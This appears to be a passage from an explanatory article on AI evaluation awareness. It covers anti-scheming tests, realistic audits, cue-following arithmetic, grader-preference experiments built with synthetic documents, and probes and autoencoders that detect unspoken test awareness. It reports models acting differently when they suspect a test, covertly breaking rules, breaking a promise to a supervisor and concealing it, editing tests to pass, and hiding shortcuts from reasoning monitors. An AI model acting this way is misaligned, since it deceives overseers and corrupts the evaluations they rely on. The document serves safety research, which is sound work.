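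Harmful behaviour is harder to study because simply comparing runs in which a model does and doesn't suspect a test can mislead. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of episodes in which they went on acting and observing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

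A model that is more careful when it suspects a test may not be behaving well for the examiner's benefit. An obviously dangerous task may make it both more suspicious and more careful, even if the suspicion itself has no effect. Suspicion also doesn't always favour caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then wrote, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *SayDo* concludes that recognising a test did not systematically affect outcomes.

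Researchers can measure how suspicion of being tested itself affects a model's behavior by editing the model's reasoning partway through and letting it continue. OpenAI and Apollo did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it treated the situation as real.

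The study's main result was that special training cut covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised alignment tests more often, so some of the improvement may come from that recognition. OpenAI has since said that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits on a larger scale and found very little effect. They used eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and four sets of 500 items: harmful requests, scenarios that reward misaligned choices, moral dilemmas and political statements. They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none. As a control, they inserted an unrelated sentence of self-reflection in the same place. They also cut remarks about being tested that a model had made on its own, and let it reason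 again until it finished without one.

They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω, on which 0.1 conventionally counts as a small effect and 0.3 as a moderate one. Inserting the sentence about a third of the way through had an effect of at most 0.06 on any of the four sets, and removing natural remarks had an effect of at most 0.12. When they compared unedited runs with and without such remarks, no category of answer differed by more than 3.7 percentage points. Choices in the misalignment scenarios stayed about the same for every model in every comparison.

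### What could reconcile the two results

The experiments differ in how much misbehaviour there was to prevent. OpenAI and Apollo built their tests to tempt models into covert action. Knecht and colleagues tested models as released, without any special pressure, and those models rarely did anything harmful. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, believing it is being watched can lower that rate by at most two percentage points. This limit could explain the small effects on harmful requests and misalignment, but it can't explain why answers to moral dilemmas and political statements barely moved, since those answers could have changed much more.

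On those items, a model that suspects a test may not know which answer the tester wants. Moral dilemmas often have no obviously flattering or good answer, unlike Salecha's questionnaires and tests of rule-breaking. Models can also guess differently, and averaging their results then hides the changes. On the political items, gpt-oss-120b moved 26 points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that moved became less willing to take a position.

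Timing probably matters as well. When Knecht and colleagues put the sentence at the very start of the reasoning, noncommittal political answers became 11 points more common, but inserting it a third of the way through had almost no effect. The models may have largely settled on an answer by then. If so, a remark about testing that appears late in the reasoning would often come after the model had already decided.

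Removing a remark about testing may not remove the belief behind it. Most of the models kept producing new remarks after the researchers cut the old ones, often until they reached the limit of 20 attempts. If a model still believed it was being tested, the edited and unedited runs would look alike. Inserting remarks avoids this problem, but a model may continue from an inserted remark without believing it.

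Finally, the models differ. OpenAI's o3 had extensive reinforcement learning, and some versions were also trained against scheming, with rewards for good behaviour in test-like situations. Such training could link the thought of a test to a change in behaviour. The eight models that Knecht and colleagues studied may not have learned this link, but the paper warns that later models could, partly through training on text that describes it.

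No published experiment seems to separate these explanations. An obvious one would edit the reasoning of both groups of models, using the same tests and situations where each misbehaves fairly often. Until someone runs it, the small effects are good evidence that a written remark about testing does not by itself invalidate a result. They are weak evidence about tests that offer tempting chances to misbehave to the strongest closed models, which developers and governments most want to assess.

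### Making tests look like ordinary use

If test cues might be distorting a result, evaluators can remove them. Xiong and colleagues (2025) made test prompts shorter and less structured and removed their labels, while keeping the request the same. Across leading models of the time, deceptive answers fell by about 25% on average and honest ones rose by about 13%. We would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when they suspect a test. Perhaps the original prompts read like role-play in which deception was expected. Rewriting prompts can therefore correct a result in either direction, but it can also change the task in ways unrelated to test awareness.

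Long tests with agents are harder to disguise because another model usually plays the user and invents the files and error messages, as in Petri, a widely used auditing tool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditing model drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts as unrealistic, the auditor revises them, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use.

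They then showed the tested model a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit chosen as more realistic | Revised audit chosen as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
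| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models improved but could still usually spot the audit. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the model in the real software programmers use for coding agents, so that its instructions and tools matched ordinary use. This alone raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only reached about 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

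The revisions also moved the audits away from what they were meant to test. This was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms reflected the purpose of the audit only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The revised audits also changed how the models behaved. Signs of misconduct became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5. Lower evaluation awareness may not explain these changes, because the revised audits also presented different temptations. In ordinary audits, a simulated user often announced a harmful aim and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised ones, the harm was hidden in routine work and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it. GPT-5.5 had mostly lost marks for drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator unasked, and the calmer audits gave it less reason for them. Ahlqvist and colleagues show that a realistic audit can be a better test and still leave it unclear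 how much the models' suspicion of being tested affected the old result.

A model may suspect a test because of the setting or because of the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to run ordinary tasks from their own institute. Models asked to tell these runs from real ones did about as well as guessing, and the best scored 62%. They could still identify the test when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

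Some of that second kind of recognition may be unavoidable, since few models have yet been given such tasks in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behavior in the test is still a fair guide to its behavior there. This is a good argument when the tasks do later turn up in real use, although a model could become less suspicious once they are routine.

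Developers can also build tests from real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, replaced the last reply with one from the new model and labelled the results automatically. Because the requests are real, their style can't reveal that it is a test. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described the approach for OpenAI in 2025 and reported that models could barely distinguish such tests from actual use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used what it calls deployment simulation to forecast misaligned behaviour, drawing on both ChatGPT conversations and internal traffic.

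Tests built from real traffic still contain some clues that they are tests, because a different model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of each conversation and found that models' ratings still depended on who had written the original. OpenAI notes that traffic changes over time and that the full setting of a conversation is hard to rebuild. This is a particular problem for an agent, whose next step depends on what it gets back from files and websites. A sample of ordinary conversations will also contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that developers write artificial tests to cover.

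Disguised tests may also become less effective as models learn the new style. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs in which it remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% on one group of alignment tests, which Anthropic said were very similar to situations it had used in training. If developers train on realistic tests, or if published examples end up in training data, later models may learn to recognise those too. Keeping some tests private and out of training would slow this down. Tests built from recent user traffic should stay effective for longer, because a model that learned to treat them as tests would have to treat many real conversations the same way.

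## How can a test measure the two skills separately?

Removing the cues from a test keeps them from affecting the score, but it doesn't show how much a model would have relied on them. To measure that, a tester can deliberately add a cue and give each question in three versions: one where the cue points to the right answer, one with no cue, and one where the cue points to a wrong answer.

### Three versions of each question

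Suppose a model has a chance *s* of solving a question by itself and a chance *c* of following a cue when it considers one. If we ignore lucky guesses for now, the model gets a question right only by solving it or by following a good cue.

Without a cue, the model scores *s*. With a cue, the score may also depend on whether the model starts with the question or the cue. A task-first model keeps any answer it has worked out and uses the cue only when it is stuck. A cue-first model considers the cue first and works on the question only if it decides not to follow the cue.

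Take 100 questions, with *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5. Given helpful cues, the task-first model solves 60 questions and follows the cue on half of the other 40, so it gets 80 right. The cue-first model follows the cue on 50 questions and solves 60% of the other 50, so it also gets 80 right. Both scores come from the same formula:

score with a helpful cue = *s* + *c* − *sc*

Subtracting *sc* avoids counting twice the questions that the model could have got right either way.

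Misleading cues separate the two models. The task-first model still solves its 60 questions, because the cues mislead it only on questions it couldn't solve anyway. The cue-first model follows the wrong cue on 50 questions and solves only 30 of the rest.

| Version of the question | Task-first model | Cue-first model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful cue | *s* + *c* − *sc* = 0.80 | *s* + *c* − *sc* = 0.80 |
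| No cue | *s* = 0.60 | *s* = 0.60 |
| Misleading cue | *s* = 0.60 | *s*(1 − *c*) = 0.30 |

A tester who used only helpful cues and no cues would see either model gain 20 points, and could not tell whether it would give up a correct answer for a bad hint. Only the conflict trial reveals that. ("First" need not mean earlier in time. A model that replies with a single letter shows no order of steps, but one of the two still has to win when they disagree.)

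The scores with a helpful cue and with no cue are enough to calculate *c*:

*c* = (score with a helpful cue − score with no cue) ÷ (1 − score with no cue)

In Pfungst's tests, Clever Hans was right 98% of the time when his questioner knew the answer and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. This gives *c* = 0.90 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.98. Pfungst hardly needed a conflict trial to interpret these figures, because a horse that can solve at most 8% of the questions has almost no right answers that a misleading cue could make wrong.

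### Why two versions are not enough

Psychologists have used this arithmetic since 1991, when Larry Jacoby published his process dissociation procedure. When people recognise a word from earlier in an experiment, they may recollect meeting it or it may just feel familiar, and an ordinary memory test doesn't show which (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). Jacoby therefore used two kinds of test. In one, people were asked to say "old" to any word they had met earlier, so recollection and familiarity both helped. In the other, they were asked to say "old" only to words they had heard, not to words they had read or solved as anagrams. Familiarity with a word they had read made a mistake more likely, and recollection could prevent it.

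Jacoby's method has no equivalent of the version without a cue, so it has to assume which process wins. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* makes the same assumption in a study of people who report what they can see while an on-screen figure sees something different. Applied to cues in a test, its equations are:

*s* = share right with a helpful cue − share of misleading cues followed

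*c* = share of misleading cues followed ÷ (1 − *s*)

The task-first model follows 20 misleading cues in 100, so the equations correctly give *s* = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and *c* = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50. The cue-first model follows 50 in 100, so the same equations give *s* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.71, and this estimate of *s* is half the model's real competence. A tester who also ran the version without a cue would see the model score 60% and know that the assumption was wrong.

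Researchers can test which order fits their data. *ABrox*, a paper about statistical software, does this for an experiment in which people quickly identify a gun or a tool after seeing a black or a white face. It compares a model in which deliberate judgement overrides the stereotype with one in which the stereotype comes first. The software picked the right model for all but a few of 200 simulated datasets. However, the test included only those two models, and real behaviour can be a mixture.

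The results of Ravikiran and Vohra's hint experiment look like such a mixture. Average scores were 49.2% with no hint and 84.9% with an expert's correct hint, which gives *c* = 0.70. With a misleading hint, purely task-first models would therefore score 49% and purely cue-first models 15%. The actual score was 30%, which is between the two.

But some of the 49.2% must have been lucky guesses, and a model that was only guessing has no worked-out answer to keep. If each question had four options and the models guessed evenly when stuck, they solved only about 32%. The task-first prediction then falls to 37%, while the cue-first prediction stays at 15%. With this correction, the models look much more like task-first ones. Doing the calculation for each model separately would be better still, because the average may combine some models that keep their answers with others that change them easily.

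### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that removing the cue changes nothing else about the question, which is hard to arrange. Balota describes a similar difficulty with the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word's ink. They are faster when the word matches the ink and slower when it names a different colour. The researcher's choice of baseline, either an unrelated word such as "car" or a row of symbols, affects how much of this difference counts as help and how much as harm. A tester of language models can likewise delete the hint or replace it with an irrelevant sentence. If those two versions give different scores, *c* depends on which one the tester treats as "no cue".

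The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to follow a cue on questions it can and can't solve. The same assumption has been the most disputed part of Jacoby's method. Critics found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated, and Jacoby and a colleague replied that such correlations can arise from pooling results across people or words. AI researchers can avoid such pooling by putting the same question to a model a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and estimating *s* and *c* for that question alone.

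Wrong cues may be less believable than right ones. A model that has only partly learned the answer may reject an implausible wrong cue but accept a right one, which makes it look more task-first than it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reduces this problem by having another model pick the most plausible wrong option as the misleading cue.

Finally, the questions need to be neither too easy nor too hard. If a model scores 95% without a cue and 97% with a helpful one, *c* is 0.4. If it scores 96% with the cue, *c* is 0.2, so a one-point difference in the score halves the estimate. If the questions are too hard, a misleading cue can barely lower the score because the model already gets almost everything wrong.

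### Why did the model follow the cue?

A model may follow a user's suggestion to please the user, or because it takes the suggestion as evidence. Shapira and colleagues tried to separate these motives in Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They told each model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. A model trying to please the user should have agreed less in private. But the user's wrong belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

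This is evidence against flattery as the main explanation, but both versions of the prompt told the model that its score depended only on factual accuracy. That instruction may have removed the reason to flatter even when the user was watching.

In another experiment, the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed a different one. The researchers then swapped the answers between the user and the source, so a preference for one answer couldn't explain the result. When models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, which also suggests they were weighing evidence.

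A model can have a low *c* without having good judgement. Shapira and colleagues also took questions that the models had first got wrong and added a claim supporting the correct answer. Across both kinds of question, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test with only misleading cues would have made Opus 5 look much better, but Opus 5 also rejected good corrections and distinguished less between the two sources than Sonnet 5 did.

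### When a judge decides what is right

Without an answer key, a tester can't easily make a cue point to a wrong answer, but can have several models do the same tasks and have every judge score every answer. Each score then depends on how good the model is, how generous the judge is, how hard the task is, and how well that model's answers suit that judge. Statisticians call this last part an interaction.

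Suppose two models get these average scores over many tasks:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 64 |
| Model B | 72 | 66 |

Model A is 10 points ahead with judge 1 and 2 points behind with judge 2. The interaction is the difference between these two leads:

(82 − 72) − (64 − 66) = 12 points

If judge 1 gave everyone five more points, or model A were five points better at everything, the interaction would still be 12. It isolates model A's advantage with judge 1 in particular. Using many tasks matters because a quirk of a single task might produce the 12 points.

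Differences in how judges use their scales can mislead testers. If judge 2 spreads its scores over half the range that judge 1 uses, a real difference in quality that judge 1 scores as 10 points will be only 5 points with judge 2, and the table will show an interaction that doesn't come from differences in taste. Testers can reduce this problem by having judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving marks.

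A taste that all the judges share is a worse problem, because it doesn't show up in the interaction. Suppose both judges give model A 8 extra points for its confident tone. The interaction is still 12, but model A looks 8 points better than it is. Adding more judges with the same taste would not help. The tester needs an outside measure of success, such as whether a program runs or whether people who read an explanation can then solve the problem. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, polite refusals impressed two different OpenAI judges but would have failed any such measure.

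An interaction also doesn't show whether model A is reading judge 1 or just has a habit that judge 1 likes. To check, the tester can have each model do every task twice, telling it once that judge 1 will score the answer and once that judge 2 will. Both judges then score both answers without knowing which judge the model expected. A model with a fixed habit will write much the same answer both times. If a model's answers score better with whichever judge it expected, it is adapting to the judge.

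### Implanting a belief about the grader

That last test is weakened because the announcement is itself a cue that the model is being tested. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried a version of it by stating in the prompt that a grader preferred one coding style and that somebody else, such as users, preferred the opposite. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style instead of the grader's. Another model's answer looked like loyalty to users, but the model had reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

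Reading the model's reasoning can help sort out such cases, if the model writes its reasons down. In a test where a user claims to be one of the model's graders, Khursheed and colleagues use an LLM judge to record separately whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test or a trick.

Højmark and colleagues kept the cue out of the prompt by changing what the model believed before the test began. For each belief, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. They then trained the model under study to predict the documents' text, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. In one document, for example, solutions written in a certain style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents describe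 only what people or graders want and never show a model acting on it, because the model under study might then simply imitate that behavior.

Most of the beliefs concerned coding habits with no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and can put text in single or double quotation marks. A program can handle errors as they occur or stop when something goes wrong.

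A test needs more than one implanted belief, because a model that learns the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them may be pleasing the grader, or may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model made a similar inference, concluding that the leadership must want to comply with the law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the training might also just bring comprehensions to mind more often.

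Their solution is to train two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both. If reading about comprehensions makes both copies use them slightly more, the increase largely cancels out in the gap. The researchers also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with the invented law, which they expected to matter least.

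The two sets of documents need to be equally persuasive, so the researchers closely matched their number and length. Anthropic had earlier trained models on opposing documents about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring, but used 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) for one side and 92.3 million for the other. It checked whether the imbalance mattered and found that most of the change in behaviour came very early in training.

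Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting them, so that they can combine habits with different starting rates. A rise from 89% to 99% then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%, because it multiplies the odds by about 12 rather than 1.5.

### Does the gap identify what a model is after?

The researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On 100 short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party the model had learned to please. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

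On three other coding tests, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its aim least well. It named users as its priority on 82% of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader on 99%. This explanation is plausible, and training did move the model's gaps towards users. But it means that a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model mainly aims to please the grader. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is easier to interpret.

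A second check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that another group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had trained. Redwood had rewarded both models for passing tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the tests. On the short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's separate judgement that the training had a weaker effect on Kimi.

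The documents did not cover editing tests, and learning only that one trick would not explain a change in the model's coding style. The larger gap therefore suggests that the training made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.

### How the gap changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3. These came from the capability training in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had seen metagaming rise. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding habits and the two directions of each conflict. The copies took 14 coding tests. Ten involved a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

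Averaged over all 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented law as training went on. The gaps between pairs that left out the grader changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents. Results on individual tests were less consistent, and on one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

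A larger concern is whether a belief about the grader can change a model's honesty. In one task, the model had to use a particular tool to finish its work, but could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

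| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail unfinished work, so it made the promise, used the tool and told nobody. The researchers hand-picked this example, but the late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on the test about falsifying records.

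The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. The early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' discussion of honesty and promises made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader. The gap between the copies is still informative, but neither copy's rate on its own shows how the original model would behave if it held the same belief about the grader.

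### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late checkpoint may follow the grader more because it remembers the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when researchers asked directly. But while working on tasks, later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often, and almost all of those mentions were about the grader. The gap may therefore partly measure which preference the model recalls while coding, rather than which it would choose after considering both.

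Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still appeared to grow. This evidence is limited because the filter kept attempts in which the model recalled only the grader's preference. On each of the ten tests that involved a moral choice, it also discarded at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's attempts. However, always recalling the grader's preference and never the user's is arguably itself a mild form of reward-seeking.

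Models could also come to recognise implanted beliefs as a trick. The researchers searched about 80,000 attempts for signs of this and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. But a model could have doubts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also said in an online discussion that fake documents may stop working on more capable models with a more coherent picture of the world.

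It is also unclear how deeply models hold such beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that documents failed to protect models from the wider misalignment that can follow from learning to reward-hack. The study tested its implanted beliefs in several ways, including whether a model drew the right consequences from them and whether it kept them when presented with counterarguments, a stricter check than asking it to recall a fact.

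One argument for using documents instead of prompts is weaker than it looks. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict in the prompt, the gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints. They count this against the prompt method because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training, and they found that it did when they used documents. But the study set out to establish that increase. A better reason to prefer documents is that models sometimes spotted the test in the prompt, though clear cases were rare.

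The o3 results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. Safety training might make a model side more with its developers, but it doesn't necessarily remove the preference for the grader. One commenter on the study pointed out that gpt-oss-120b had safety training before its release and still leaned towards the grader.

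### Whose preference wins and how good the work is

The grader gap is very weak evidence of competence. In the coding-style tests, both styles are correct and the researchers discarded attempts that produced no valid solution, so an excellent programmer and a mediocre one could both have a gap of 86 points. In the promise task, the late checkpoint kept its word 91% of the time with one belief and 13% with the other, so it could clearly do either. The difference came from what it believed about the grader and the leadership.

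To measure competence as well, a tester could run hidden tests on the code from both copies and from the original model. If the code works equally often in all three, following the grader's taste affects only style. If it works less often when the grader favors something awkward, the model is sacrificing correctness to match the grader's taste, as a cue-first model does when it gives up a right answer.

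The gap does depend on a model's skill at remembering what the grader wants and noticing that it applies. A gap near zero can mean that the model doesn't care what the grader rewards, or that it didn't remember what the grader wants. When Kimi K2.5 attempted the promise task, its reasoning mentioned the implanted preference about error handling only about 1% of the time, and its error handling hardly changed. We can't tell from that result whether Kimi would have pleased the grader if it had remembered the preference.

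## Can researchers see inside a model which skill it is using?

In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote much less about graders after later training, but the text could not show whether it had stopped reasoning about them. Some researchers therefore examine a model's activations for signs of a grader or test that it doesn't mention.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and training reinforces whichever works. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was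 solving the problem. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed the words to see how this affected the behaviour. They used models that had learned in training to write Python type hints more often in test-like situations than in ordinary use. (Type hints are optional labels in a program that show what kind of value a function expects, such as a number or text.) The researchers could therefore use the hints to judge how the model was treating the task without relying on its reasoning.

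The researchers had the models rewrite parts of their reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like situations. In a smaller replication with Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points.

We can infer little about ordinary models from the size of these gaps, because training had put the link between tests and type hints into this model. The model may also have expressed the distinction in its reasoning using other words, such as a remark about professional coding standards. Either way, a tester who relied on explicit mentions would have missed the effect. The result is also consistent with the idea that Knecht and colleagues saw little change because a belief remained after they cut the remarks.

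### Probes look for a chosen concept

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *linear probe* looks for a concept along one direction in that space. A simple way to build one is to record activations on prompts that involve the concept and on matched prompts that don't, and then subtract:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

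Suppose activations had only two numbers. If prompts about grading average (3, 5) and matched prompts average (3, 1), subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0, 4). The averages differ only in the second number. Researchers can then use cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely a new activation points the same way. An activation that differs from the overall average by (1, 2) scores 0.89, and one that differs by (2, 0) scores 0.

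A probe picks up whatever differs between the two sets of prompts, which may not be the difference the researchers had in mind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 200 real chat messages as examples of ordinary use, and 100 school maths problems and 100 questions about common misconceptions as examples of tests. In every model it studied, the probes told the two groups apart with an AUROC above 0.7, while about 95% of the samples from two Qwen3 models expressed no awareness of being tested. But a probe that only recognised maths problems would also do fairly well, and the paper's comparison with random probes can't rule out that its probes were doing this.

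Montoya and colleagues addressed this problem by training their probes on prompts unrelated to coding and then applying them to coding tasks. After the stated awareness had disappeared, the probes still scored 0.81 on Nemotron and 0.71 on Qwen3.5. Nemotron had the clearer internal signal but a much smaller behaviour gap, so the strength of a signal is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's behaviour.

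These scores show that activations differ between situations the researchers labelled as tests and those they labelled as ordinary use, but not whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To get labels for recognition, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The paper then built detectors from the original model, which had not been trained to use the symbol, and used them to predict when the trained model would print it.

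The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts and did no better than guessing on two of them. The best version of a tool that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and the best version of one that answers questions about activations reached 0.63. Some detectors scored very well on one set of prompts, but the opening word of each prompt in that set, "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

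The symbol is an imperfect label, though. The model printed it on almost every MMLU question but on only 5% of a set of harmful requests, even though the original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14% of those requests. The training seems to have tied the symbol to questions that look like exams. A detector that correctly picked up suspicion about somebody's motives would therefore have been scored as wrong when the symbol was absent.

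### Descriptions that can be wrong

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead produces a short description in ordinary English of whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes the description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, which the researchers measure as:

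variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a guess at the mean scores 0. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true. When the text was about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a specific source that the text never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens.

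*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how inaccurate an NLA's descriptions can be while it still reconstructs well. Before the main training, an NLA learns to write by imitating descriptions from Claude. The experimenters trained one NLA on ordinary descriptions and a second on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After the main training, their reconstructions explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively. But a judge found only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second's.

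A likely reason is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. The experiment used a small, old model, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate. Even so, a good reconstruction is not evidence that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. More training alone doesn't fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the standard method made descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

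Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still make a reasonable case that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of a test. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any token referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic. The rate on evaluations also tended to fall when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic.

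Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, so these checks don't show that the model believes it is being tested. They are right, but the distinction matters less in testing than in philosophy. If a model behaves better in response to artificial wording, its test results will be misleading whether or not it believes it is being tested.

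### Steering as a kind of blinder

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affects the answer. Pfungst faced a similar question about Clever Hans, who might have looked at his questioner without needing to. He fitted the horse with blinders, and Hans could no longer answer correctly when he couldn't see the questioner. Steering is the nearest equivalent in a language model. Researchers leave the prompt alone and weaken a concept while the model works:

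new activation = old activation − strength × direction

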